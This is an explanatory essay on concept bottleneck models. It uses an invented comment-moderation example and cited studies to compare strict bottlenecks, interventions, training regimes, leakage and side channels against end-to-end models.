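# Concept Bottleneck Models and the Cost of Forcing Judgments Through Features

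## How a concept bottleneck model reaches a decision

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches a decision in two steps. It first predicts a short list of features that people have defined and named, called concepts, and then computes the decision from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on two tasks, grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying birds in photographs. Their x-ray model estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and grades the knee from those ten numbers. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that number and get a new grade.

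The drawback is that anything the list leaves out cannot affect the decision. This may matter little for knee x-rays, since radiologists themselves use these features to assign the grade. People who moderate comments or mark essays may instead read the whole text and then reach a verdict. If so, the question is what is lost when a model has to judge the same text through a list of features.

Systems that reach decisions through named features existed before the term "concept bottleneck model". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as age, hair colour and eyeglasses. A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. It was right 83.62 percent of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs,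 and no earlier method had done as well. Named traits were limited because many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe concisely, so Kumar and colleagues added classifiers that scored how closely a feature such as the mouth resembled that of a reference person. The two sets together reached 85.29 percent. In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used a layer of attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which their system had only a description and no training images. Neural networks trained end to end, meaning straight from input to answer, later overtook such systems. One of them, *DeepFace* (2014), reached 97.35 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

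Koh and colleagues rebuilt the design with deep networks and came close to the accuracy of end-to-end models on the tasks they tested. Many variants followed. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works and found that over 80 percent dealt only with images. Little of the literature covers text, which essay marking and comment moderation usually involve.

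### From a comment to a verdict

A function *g* turns the input *x* into *k* concept values, one for each concept, and a function *f*, the concept-to-label map, turns those values into a decision. The model's output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Usually *g* is a large neural network whose inner workings nobody can read, while *f* is small enough to write down. In Knab and colleagues' survey, a linear map, which multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results, is by far the most common choice for *f*. A model is a strict bottleneck if the input can affect the decision only through the predicted concepts.

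A concept bottleneck model requires few changes to an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues resize one of the network's layers to *k* units and add a training penalty that pushes each unit to match one concept. The training examples need concept annotations, but new cases do not.

Consider an invented model that decides whether to remove a comment from an online forum. (Real ones exist: *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model for hate speech and for counter speech, the replies that answer hate with facts, warnings or empathy.) The invented model has three concepts, "obscene", "attacks a person" and "threat", each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its concept-to-label map has weights of 2, 3 and 4 and a bias, or starting value, of −3:

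score = 2 × obscene + 3 × attacks a person + 4 × threat − 3

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability of removal, so a score of 0 means even odds. A comment that contains swearing about a software update, but none of the model's other concepts, scores 2 − 3 = −1. Its probability of removal is 0.27, so it stays up.

| Concepts present | Score | Probability of removal |
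|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0.05 |
| Obscene | −1 | 0.27 |
| Attacks a person | 0 | 0.50 |
| Threat | 1 | 0.73 |
| Obscene, attacks a person | 2 | 0.88 |
| Obscene, threat | 3 | 0.95 |
| Attacks a person, threat | 4 | 0.98 |
| All three | 6 | >0.99 |

With yes-or-no concepts, the model can only give the outputs in those eight rows. It gives banter between old friends and abuse from a stranger the same probability if their three answers match. Whether that is a fault depends on completeness, which means that the concepts capture everything in the input that is relevant to the label.

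The linear map can also lose part of a judgment, even when the concepts cover every relevant fact, because it weighs each concept separately. "Obscene" adds 2 points no matter what else the comment contains. Some moderators might think that swearing is harmless by itself but makes an attack on a person worse, and no choice of three weights can express that view. Expressing it requires a more flexible *f* or a fourth concept for obscene attacks.

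In most models, concept values are not exactly zero or one. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguishes soft models, which pass *f* the predicted probability of each concept, from hard models, which pass it only presence or absence. Suppose that *g* gives a comment 0.9 for obscene, 0.4 for attacking a person and 0.1 for a threat. A soft model computes 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.4 − 3 = 0.4, which gives a removal probability of 0.60. Rounding each concept value to the nearest whole number leaves only "obscene" and brings the probability back down to 0.27. Park's version of the hard model instead averages the removal probabilities in all eight rows of the table, weighting each row by how likely it is, and gets 0.53. With the same concept predictions and weights, the soft model and Park's hard model remove the comment, while rounding keeps it.

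Knab and colleagues separate choosing and defining the concepts from tying each one to patterns in the data. In the forum example, deciding whether "damn" counts as obscene is part of defining the concept, and training a detector for obscenity is part of tying it to the data. Early work relied on experts for the list of concepts and on human annotations for the detectors. Many recent systems get the list from a language model and use a pretrained model to detect the concepts, which saves labour but makes the concept values only as good as that model. Other systems find recurring patterns in the data before anyone names them.

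### Correcting a concept

Suppose that the sweary comment was aimed at another user, and *g* missed this. A moderator looks at the three concept values and changes "attacks a person" from absent to present. The score becomes 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.88, and the comment is removed. Replacing a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputing the decision is called an intervention. An intervention doesn't retrain the model, so *g* may make the same mistake on the next comment.

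Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built this into a working interface in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Their model tells two species of sparrow apart by six visual concepts, including "striped chest" and "white throat". Its second stage uses logistic regression, the same kind of map as in the forum example. The interface shows each concept as a box, blue if the model detected it and grey if not. In one illustration, the model fails to detect a striped chest and predicts the wrong species, and switching that one box on corrects the prediction.

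Corrections are less straightforward when *f* takes the network's raw, unbounded scores as input instead of zeros and ones or probabilities, because no obvious number stands for "present". In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's raw scores across the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They called the method ad hoc and suspected that it made corrections less effective.

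A standard intervention also changes only the concept that the person corrects. Park objects that real concepts are correlated. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too, so learning about the crown should change the estimate for the throat. In the forum model, a moderator might mark a missed threat as present while "attacks a person" stays at absent, even though most threats target someone. Park's model recalculates the probabilities of the remaining concepts after each correction.

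Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not a fact in the world. Setting "attacks a person" to absent shows what the model would do with that value, but not what human moderators would have done had the author left the insult out. A concept can also be useful without causing the label. In an example of theirs, swelling might go along with arthritis without causing it, and correcting a wrong value for swelling could still improve the model's grade.

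Two measures describe how well such a model works. Concept accuracy is how closely the predicted concepts match human annotations. Task fidelity is how closely the decisions match the target labels, which in moderation or marking are usually human verdicts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses this term for the accuracy of the final predictions. Either measure can be high while the other is low. If *g* misses the swearing in a comment that also attacks and threatens someone, the model is still right to remove the comment even though it got the swearing concept wrong. If all three concepts are right but the weights are bad, the decision can be wrong, and correcting the concepts won't fix it. Auditability, a separate property, is how far an outsider can check what a decision was based on and test whether it would change.

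### Three ways to train the two stages

Each training example contains a comment, the annotators' answers about its concepts, and the moderators' verdict. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting *g* and *f* to data of this kind.

Independent training fits the two stages separately. The network *g* learns to predict the annotators' answers from the comments, and *f* learns to predict the verdicts from the annotators' answers. The weights in *f* then describe how the verdict depends on the concepts as people understood them. In use, however, *f* receives the predictions of *g*, errors included, which it was never trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch as a drawback of independent training and describes sequential training as a compromise.

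In sequential training, *g* learns first, as before, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions. If the threat detector flags harmless talk about video games, training can give "threat" a lower weight to compensate. The weight then reflects how accurate the detector is as well as how serious threats are. Another drawback, which Knab and colleagues note, is that corrections can have unintuitive effects. If a detector seldom outputs anything above 0.7, *f* gets little training on values as high as the 1 that a moderator types in.

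Joint training fits both stages at once. It minimises a weighted sum over the training examples:

total loss = label loss of *f*(*g*(*x*)) + λ × (sum of the concept losses of *g*(*x*))

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily training penalizes wrong concepts relative to wrong decisions. As λ approaches 0, the concept losses have less effect on training, and the result approaches an ordinary end-to-end model. As λ grows very large, the concept losses determine *g* almost entirely, and the result approaches sequential training.

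A numerical example shows what happens in between. Suppose that moderators removed a joke about a recent plane crash. It contains no obscenity, no attack on a person and no threat, so with correct concept values it scores −3, and the model gives removal a probability of only 0.05. If training raises the "obscene" value for such jokes from 0 to 0.4 while the weights in *f* stay fixed, the score rises to −2.2 and the probability of removal to 0.10. Under the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, the label loss falls by 0.74 and the concept loss rises by 0.51. The change therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 1.46, and joint training will push the model towards it.

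The joke is no more obscene than before, and a value of 0.4 still rounds to "not obscene", so a count of right and wrong concepts would miss the change. But the value now partly reflects that moderators dislike this kind of comment. Leakage is information in a concept's predicted value that is not part of the concept's meaning. It can raise task fidelity, as it does here, but it makes the value harder to interpret or correct. Koh and colleagues saw this danger in an x-ray model with λ set to 0.01, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

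None of the three regimes has become standard. Independent training suits people who want to correct concepts, according to Knab and colleagues, but it can require concept labels to train both stages, and those are often hard to get.

### Other ways to use concepts

An end-to-end model of the forum would map the comment directly to a probability of removal. It could use anything in the text, including tone and in-jokes that aren't on any list of concepts, but a moderator would have no concept values to inspect or change.

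A model that predicts concepts is a bottleneck model only if it computes its verdict from them. In a multitask model, one network predicts the verdict and the concepts side by side, and predicting the concepts is only an extra training task. The screen might show "attacks a person: absent" next to "remove". Changing "absent" to "present" would leave the verdict unchanged because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the verdict does not depend on that output.

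A side channel is an extra path by which information reaches the decision without passing through the named concepts. Designers add one when they suspect that the list of concepts is incomplete. In the forum model, it could be a fourth term in the score, computed by a neural network from the full text. If the model wrongly flags an obscene comment as an attack on a person, and the extra term adds 2 points, partly because the network reacts to the same misleading phrase, the score is 2 + 3 − 3 + 2 = 4. When a moderator sets "attacks a person" to absent, the score falls to 1, a probability of 0.73, so the comment still comes down. The strict model's probability would have dropped to 0.27, and the comment would have stayed up. The moderator's correction doesn't remove the phrase's effect on the side channel.

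Researchers can also look for concepts after training, for instance by testing whether some combination of a network's internal signals tracks obscenity. This works even on networks that were not designed around concepts. However, *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) explains that the prediction may not use a concept found this way. A network may detect obscenity but base its prediction on something else. Ranjbar and colleagues' own system, which they tested on toxic comments among other texts, places its learned features on the path to the prediction and names them only afterwards. To check that the features matter, they switch off those that most support a prediction and compare the effect with switching off the same number of randomly chosen features. This gives evidence that the prediction relies on the features, but they do not take it as proof that each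 one is a clean concept.

### When the answer is an evaluation

Deciding whether to remove a comment, unlike identifying a bird species or grading arthritis, is a normative task. Its correct answer is an evaluation, such as whether someone broke a rule or how good an essay is. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied this distinction by writing four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Each code prohibited three factual features. One group of participants answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. The result is called a descriptive label. Another group read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it, which produced a normative label.

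Like a strict bottleneck, the descriptive route first identifies features and then applies a fixed formula to them. A concept bottleneck model is more flexible because it can learn its weights from normative labels, so "obscene" can count for less than "threat" if people treat it that way. But if two comments have the same concept values, the model cannot respond to any other difference between them.

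Balagopalan and colleagues regard normative judgment as a holistic process that does not split neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. A holistic judgment is one overall verdict on a case, given without first scoring separate concepts. It can still use explicit criteria. In the holistic half of the grading experiment in Jönsson and Balan's *Analytic or Holistic* (2018), teachers read all of a student's work together and measured it against official criteria, without first grading each assignment. This is only a rough parallel to judging without a list of concepts, because the parts were separate assignments rather than features of one text. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, the people who judged rule violations directly also had a list of features, but they gave their verdict first and then ticked the features that justified it.

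## The case for deciding only through named concepts

On the strict view, a model's decision should depend only on its named concepts, even if people judge a comment as a whole and find their reasons afterwards, because the reasons on the screen are then the ones that produced the decision. Suppose the forum model removes a comment and shows "attacks a person: present". The comment's author can object that the insult was a quotation. If the moderator agrees and changes the value to absent, the score drops by exactly 3 points, and both can see whether the comment is restored.

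A strict model is also easier to repair. Knab and colleagues point out that when it makes a mistake, its developers can check whether it detected the concepts badly or combined correct concepts wrongly. For example, they can give the forum model more examples of threats if it keeps missing them, or correct its weights if it detects threats but leaves the comments up.

Whether these benefits justify a strict bottleneck depends largely on how much it reduces accuracy, and for which tasks.

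### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Two years before the term "concept bottleneck model" appeared, Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read. The usual alternative is to keep a black box, a model that is secret or too complicated to follow, and train a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objected that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and users don't know which those are.

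An explanation can also match the black box's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS never uses it. Outsiders could not check the formula directly because it is a trade secret.

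Rudin presents a model with three rules, which an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the same data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone who reads the rules can see that being young counts against a defendant, and can argue that it shouldn't in court decisions.

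A short list of concepts also makes it easier to see what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are meant to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A moderator who sees only three concepts in the forum model knows that whether the two users are friends is not an input to its decision. Short lists also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one.

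Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off against each other. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data and to false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Hoadley, a researcher at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, a result that *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) presents as further evidence against a trade-off. *Falling Trees* (2026) also cites several proofs that competitive simpler models exist for noisy tabular data.

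Most of this evidence comes from structured data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. The grid data were messier and included free-text trouble tickets, but the most accurate models there used meaningful features that the team had constructed. Rudin makes the claim most strongly for data with such features. Comments and essays don't come with such features, and the network that turns a text into concept values is itself a black box. A concept bottleneck model therefore satisfies Rudin's demand only in its second stage. Defenders of the strict view can reasonably reply that a moderator can check "contains a threat" against the comment without knowing how the network detected it. This reply is weaker for a concept such as "clear thesis", because two teachers may disagree about whether an essay has one.

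Rudin also considers a legal rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither rule would forbid a black box that is clearly more accurate. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but had worked mainly on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

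### Knees and birds

To test whether the design could compete on raw images, Koh and colleagues trained bottlenecks in all three ways on each of two datasets and compared them with a standard end-to-end model. The x-ray dataset contained 36,369 observations of knees, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird dataset, CUB, contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

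| Model | X-ray error (root mean square, in grades) | Bird error (share of photographs misidentified) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 0.175 |

On x-rays, none of the bottleneck models did worse than the standard model, and two did slightly better. On birds, all of them did worse. The joint model's accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points lower, but joint training lets the label loss reshape the concept values. The two models whose concept detectors learned only from the concept annotations were more than 6 points less accurate than the standard model.

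Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concept values with those radiologists had recorded. Replacing two of the ten values cut the error in the x-ray grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck was the least accurate of the three before correction and the most accurate once all ten values were right, as one would expect, since its second stage had learned from true concept values. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected.

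Such a model can still be hard to read. The second stage of the x-ray model was a small three-layer neural network, which is harder to follow than a list of weights. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear map, the model was about as accurate as before, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

The bottleneck also needed less data on x-rays. A sequential model that learned from about a quarter of the dataset performed as well as the standard model did with all of it. On birds there was no comparable saving. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified setting, in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of the input and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Excess error is the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two models' excess errors satisfies

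excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions, a label variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the bound is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it rises to 0.55. The bottleneck thus helps most when there are few concepts and people can annotate them more reliably than the label. For moderation, that would require people to agree more about what counts as a threat than about what to remove. The derivation also assumes completeness, since the label depends on the input only through the concepts.

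Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when a misleading clue disappears. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the bottlenecks misidentified 48 to 50 percent. Several species share each concept, so "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds during training and was less tied to any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect every list of concepts to give this protection.

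Their results also bear on Rudin's objection to explaining a model after it is trained. When they tried to recover the same concepts from trained standard models, the results were less accurate than the bottleneck models' predictions. On birds, the average concept error was 9 percent for the standard models and 3 percent for the bottleneck models.

### Why these tasks suited the design

Both tasks favoured a bottleneck. Radiologists use the x-ray concepts to assign the grade, so the list comes close to defining the label. The dataset strengthens this connection because radiologists scored eight of the ten concepts, all except the two that measure joint space, only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Everyone else received zeros, so a bone spur score above zero means that the person had at some point met the standard threshold for arthritis.

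The zeros also made it impossible to distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. That was sensible for a first test, but it meant the model no longer had to make a distinction that the concepts could not express. A forum could not so easily merge "remove" and "keep" whenever its concepts failed to separate them.

The bird concepts were also favourable because all photographs of a species had the same 112 values. A single crowdworker had labelled each photograph, which made individual annotations noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows showed black wings, every crow counted as black-winged, even if its wings were out of sight. A model that recognised the species could therefore get every concept right without looking for any of them.

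Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much this matters. The species-level values agree with the original annotations of individual photographs in only about 82 percent of cases. The best classifier given only the original annotations identified 37.5 percent of the birds. A joint bottleneck reached 72.6 percent when it learned from species-level values and 58.2 percent when it learned from the original annotations. The 37.5 percent isn't a strict ceiling, because the annotations contain mistakes and a photograph can show shades of colour that a yes-or-no label cannot. Still, the named concepts as people annotated them seem to account for only part of the bottleneck's accuracy, and some of the rest may be leakage.

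The problem is not limited to one experiment. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tallied the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 and found the bird dataset in 72 of them.

### Concept lists from language models

People who annotate training data with a list of 100 concepts must give 100 answers for each example. Language models removed most of that work. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, a system in which GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class of image, such as what an axolotl looks like. Another model splits the sentences into short phrases. An algorithm then picks phrases that fit one class much better than the others and that don't repeat each other. CLIP, a pretrained model, scores how well each phrase matches an image. These scores are the concept values, and a linear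 map turns them into a decision.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier that used CLIP's image features directly. Over 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 63.4 percent accuracy with one training image per class, against 51.7 percent for the direct classifier. The advantage was gone by four images per class, and with all the training data LaBo was slightly behind, at 85.7 against 87.4 percent. The language model's knowledge of what each class looks like apparently made up for the shortage of training images.

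Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, scaled the approach to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, using 4,505 concepts. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, things that often appear near it, and broader categories that contain it. They then shortened the list with several filters. One deleted any phrase too similar to a class name, because a concept that restates the answer doesn't explain it. In moderation, "should be removed" would be such a concept. Another filter deleted concepts that the network could not detect reliably. The resulting models scored between 2.4 and 5 points below standard ones on five datasets. On ImageNet, the concept model scored 71.95 percent and the standard model 76.13 percent.

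For text, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called CB-LLM. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a second model scores how close every training text is in meaning to each concept. A language model then learns to predict those scores, and a linear layer uses the predicted scores to choose a class. CB-LLM scored about 1 point below an ordinary fine-tuned model on encyclopedia categories and between 4 and 5 points below on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news topics.

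An extra training step narrowed the gap to about half a point or less, and CB-LLM scored slightly higher on two datasets. The step sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed that concept for a class other than the text's own. If "rude staff" came from the list for negative reviews, a positive review that mentions rude staff gets a zero for it. Sun and colleagues describe this as correcting inaccurate scores, and it probably does remove many errors. But it uses the text's correct label to set the concept scores, so the scores partly reflect the class. Part of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from the labels rather than from better detection of the concepts.

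These text tasks also differ from marking or moderation. A Yelp label records whether a customer liked a business, which a reader can usually tell from the review. Other researchers have built bottleneck models for essays and hate speech, where the label evaluates the text itself.

### The accuracy gap in 2026

High accuracy does not prove that a model needed its concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list with random strings of letters, and a linear bottleneck still scored above 85 percent on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. This happens because many recent systems, including that of Oikarinen and colleagues, use one matrix to turn image features into concept values and a second to turn concept values into a decision. Multiplying the two gives a single matrix from features to decision, so the model can work as an ordinary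 linear classifier whatever the concepts are called.

Tapli and colleagues prevented this by adding a non-linear step before the concept values. Replacing the concept names with random strings then lowered the score by about 25 points, which suggests that the names had started to matter. With relevant concepts, the bottleneck scored 82.3 percent on the 100 classes, against 91.3 percent for a linear classifier on the same image features. Training the bottleneck to imitate that classifier raised its score to 85.5 percent. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, the bottleneck scored 33.6 percent, or 35.4 percent with imitation, against 47.3 percent for the linear classifier. The gap may be wider there because a scene such as a kitchen is harder to describe with a list of visible features than an animal is.

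Better image networks shrink the accuracy gap between bottleneck models and direct classifiers. With the strongest network Tapli and colleagues tried, the best bottleneck scored 96.1 percent on the 100 classes and the direct classifier scored 96.6 percent. The gap therefore depends partly on how well the underlying network represents the input, and it may continue to narrow as networks improve. Tapli and colleagues caution that their imitation-trained models still need testing for leakage.

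Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, came even closer to black-box accuracy by dropping the list of concepts written in advance. Their method starts from patterns that a separate network found in the data, keeps those that best reproduce a black box's decisions, and then names them. Over six image datasets, it used 145 concepts on average and scored 0.4 points below the black box. On news topics, it needed about 94 concepts and lost 0.2 points. This shows that a small bottleneck can be accurate, but nobody defined its concepts beforehand. If the black box relies on a misleading shortcut, the bottleneck will copy it. Stammer and colleagues reply that people can check a few dozen names but not thousands.

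In real datasets, it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the model, the annotations or the list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing tasks with known rules. In one, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. An end-to-end network reached 88 percent accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model with each of five lists of concepts, before and after perfectly accurate corrections.

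| Source of the concepts | No corrections | At most one concept corrected per robot | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| What annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, with CLIP labelling the pictures | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| A language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

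The first row gives the strongest support for the strict view. The bottleneck model is initially less accurate than the end-to-end network, but becomes more accurate after a single correction per robot. The gain depends on how accurate the corrections are. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80 percent of the time raised accuracy to 88.6 percent with at most one correction, but only to 86.0 percent when correcting every concept.

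In the second row, the concept model remains less accurate than the end-to-end network however many concepts are corrected. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointed or flat, but the annotators' list names only the six foot shapes in the training sample. Four in ten test robots have a shape that isn't on the list. Even with every concept corrected, the model classifies 77 percent of those robots correctly, compared with 92 percent of the others. A moderation list that names particular slurs would fail in a similar way when users invent a new one.

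The results in the last three rows are worse for automated lists, because true concept values made those models less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues traced the loss to leakage, meaning that the models had relied on small differences in the concept values that any correction erased.

They also tested whether developers can safely write their own knowledge into the second stage, which is another advantage of being able to read it. Robots of both types have knees, so a developer might reasonably prevent the model from counting knees as evidence against one type. Under the true rule, knees do count against that type, but the detector could not detect them. The restriction raised accuracy before corrections, so a developer who checked only that figure would have approved it, but it cut the gain from correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

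The bottleneck had a much larger advantage in the other task. A model had to judge from pictures whether completed Sudoku grids were valid, and could pass any grid it was unsure about to a person. It had to be right on 99 percent of the grids it decided itself. The bottleneck had 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and decided about 80 percent of the grids without help. The end-to-end network decided only about 3 percent. It was rarely confident enough, probably because it had to learn the whole rule at once. When the handwriting was hard to read, the bottleneck's share fell to 59 percent, because a mistake about any one of the 27 concepts can make a valid grid look invalid.

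Skirzyński and colleagues expect the advantage to carry over to checking documents, where a form is valid only if it meets many conditions. Forum rules that forbid a list of specific things have the same structure if moderators apply them as written.

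## The case for letting the model use more than its named concepts

Suppose a forum bans slurs, but its moderators leave a comment up if it only quotes a slur to report it, or if members of the targeted group use the word about themselves. A strict model whose only relevant concept is "contains a slur" cannot reproduce these decisions, because every comment containing a slur has the same concept value. The developers could add a concept for quotation, but the concepts might still miss sarcasm or a private joke.

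Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every feature a future task will need. Lists generated by language models don't solve this, since the models built on them still tend to be less accurate than end-to-end networks. On this view, people won't use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives, so a model with an incomplete list needs information about the input beyond its named concepts.

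### The price of a strict bottleneck

Information theory gives an exact measure of the missing information. Let *X* be the input (a comment), *Y* the label (whether the comment breaks the rule), and *C* the concept values that the model computes from the comment. The conditional entropy H(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the comment. H(*Y*|*C*) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing only the concept values. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

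A model's log loss on a comment is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right answer. Among comments with the same concept values, let *p* be the true frequencies of the labels and *q* the probabilities that the model gives them. Then, on average,

log loss = H(*Y*|*C*) + average of D(*p* ‖ *q*)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the lowest log loss that a strict model can reach is H(*Y*|*C*). By the same argument, the lowest for a model that sees the whole comment is H(*Y*|*X*). The difference between them is

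H(*Y*|*C*) − H(*Y*|*X*) = H(*Y*|*C*) − H(*Y*|*X*, *C*) = I(*Y*; *X*|*C*)

The first step holds because the model computes *C* from *X*, so someone who has the comment learns nothing more from the concept values. The second step is the definition of conditional mutual information, I(*Y*; *X*|*C*), which is how much someone who knows the concept values could still learn about the label from the comment. It is never negative, so a strict bottleneck cannot improve on the best log loss. If it is zero, the concepts are complete, and Espinosa Zarlenga defines completeness as a value close to zero.

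This result concerns the best possible models. When training data is limited, a strict model can still do better than an end-to-end one, as Koh and colleagues found with a quarter of their x-rays.

Now take 100 comments that contain a slur. Moderators judge that 70 break the rule and that the other 30 quote or reclaim the word. If no concept marks this difference, the best strict model gives all 100 the same removal probability, 0.7. It removes them all and is wrong about 30. Its uncertainty per comment is

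−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

A model that detects quotation and reclaimed use has no uncertainty left and makes no mistakes, so the strict bottleneck loses 0.88 bits of information per comment. The table shows how this loss changes when the strict model has one more concept.

| Extra concept | Errors in 100 comments | Remaining uncertainty per comment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.88 bits |
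| "Addresses another user": true of 50 comments, of which 45 break the rule | 30 | 0.73 bits |
| "Quotes or reclaims the slur", with a detector that finds 20 of the 30 | 10 | 0.43 bits |
| "Quotes or reclaims the slur", with a perfect detector | 0 | 0 bits |

The second row shows that a concept can carry information about the label without preventing any errors. The model is more confident about comments that address someone, but half of the comments that don't address anyone still break the rule, so it has to guess about those.

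Averages can also hide the problem. If the forum receives 900 other comments for which the concepts fully determine the correct decision, the model is right about 97 percent of all comments, and the average information lost falls to 0.088 bits per comment. But the model still removes every comment that quotes or reclaims a slur.

A soft model can get around the limit through leakage. For example, it could learn to score "contains a slur" at 0.9 for attacks and 0.6 for quotations, which would let the second stage tell them apart. Yes-or-no values prevent this but reduce accuracy. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Havasi and colleagues responded in 2022 by keeping yes-or-no concepts and adding a side channel for the missing information.

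### Adding information beside or inside the concepts

The simplest side channel is a set of extra units without annotated meanings. In a hybrid model, which Mahinpei and colleagues proposed in 2021, the network outputs these units' values alongside the usual concept values, and the second stage receives both. Only the moderators' verdicts shape the extra values, so one of them may come to track quotation if that helps predict the verdicts.

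A residual connection adds a correction to the concept-based score, like the extra term in the forum example. A second predictor computes the correction from the network's internal features. A moderator can see how many points came from the concepts and how many from the correction, but not why the correction has that value.

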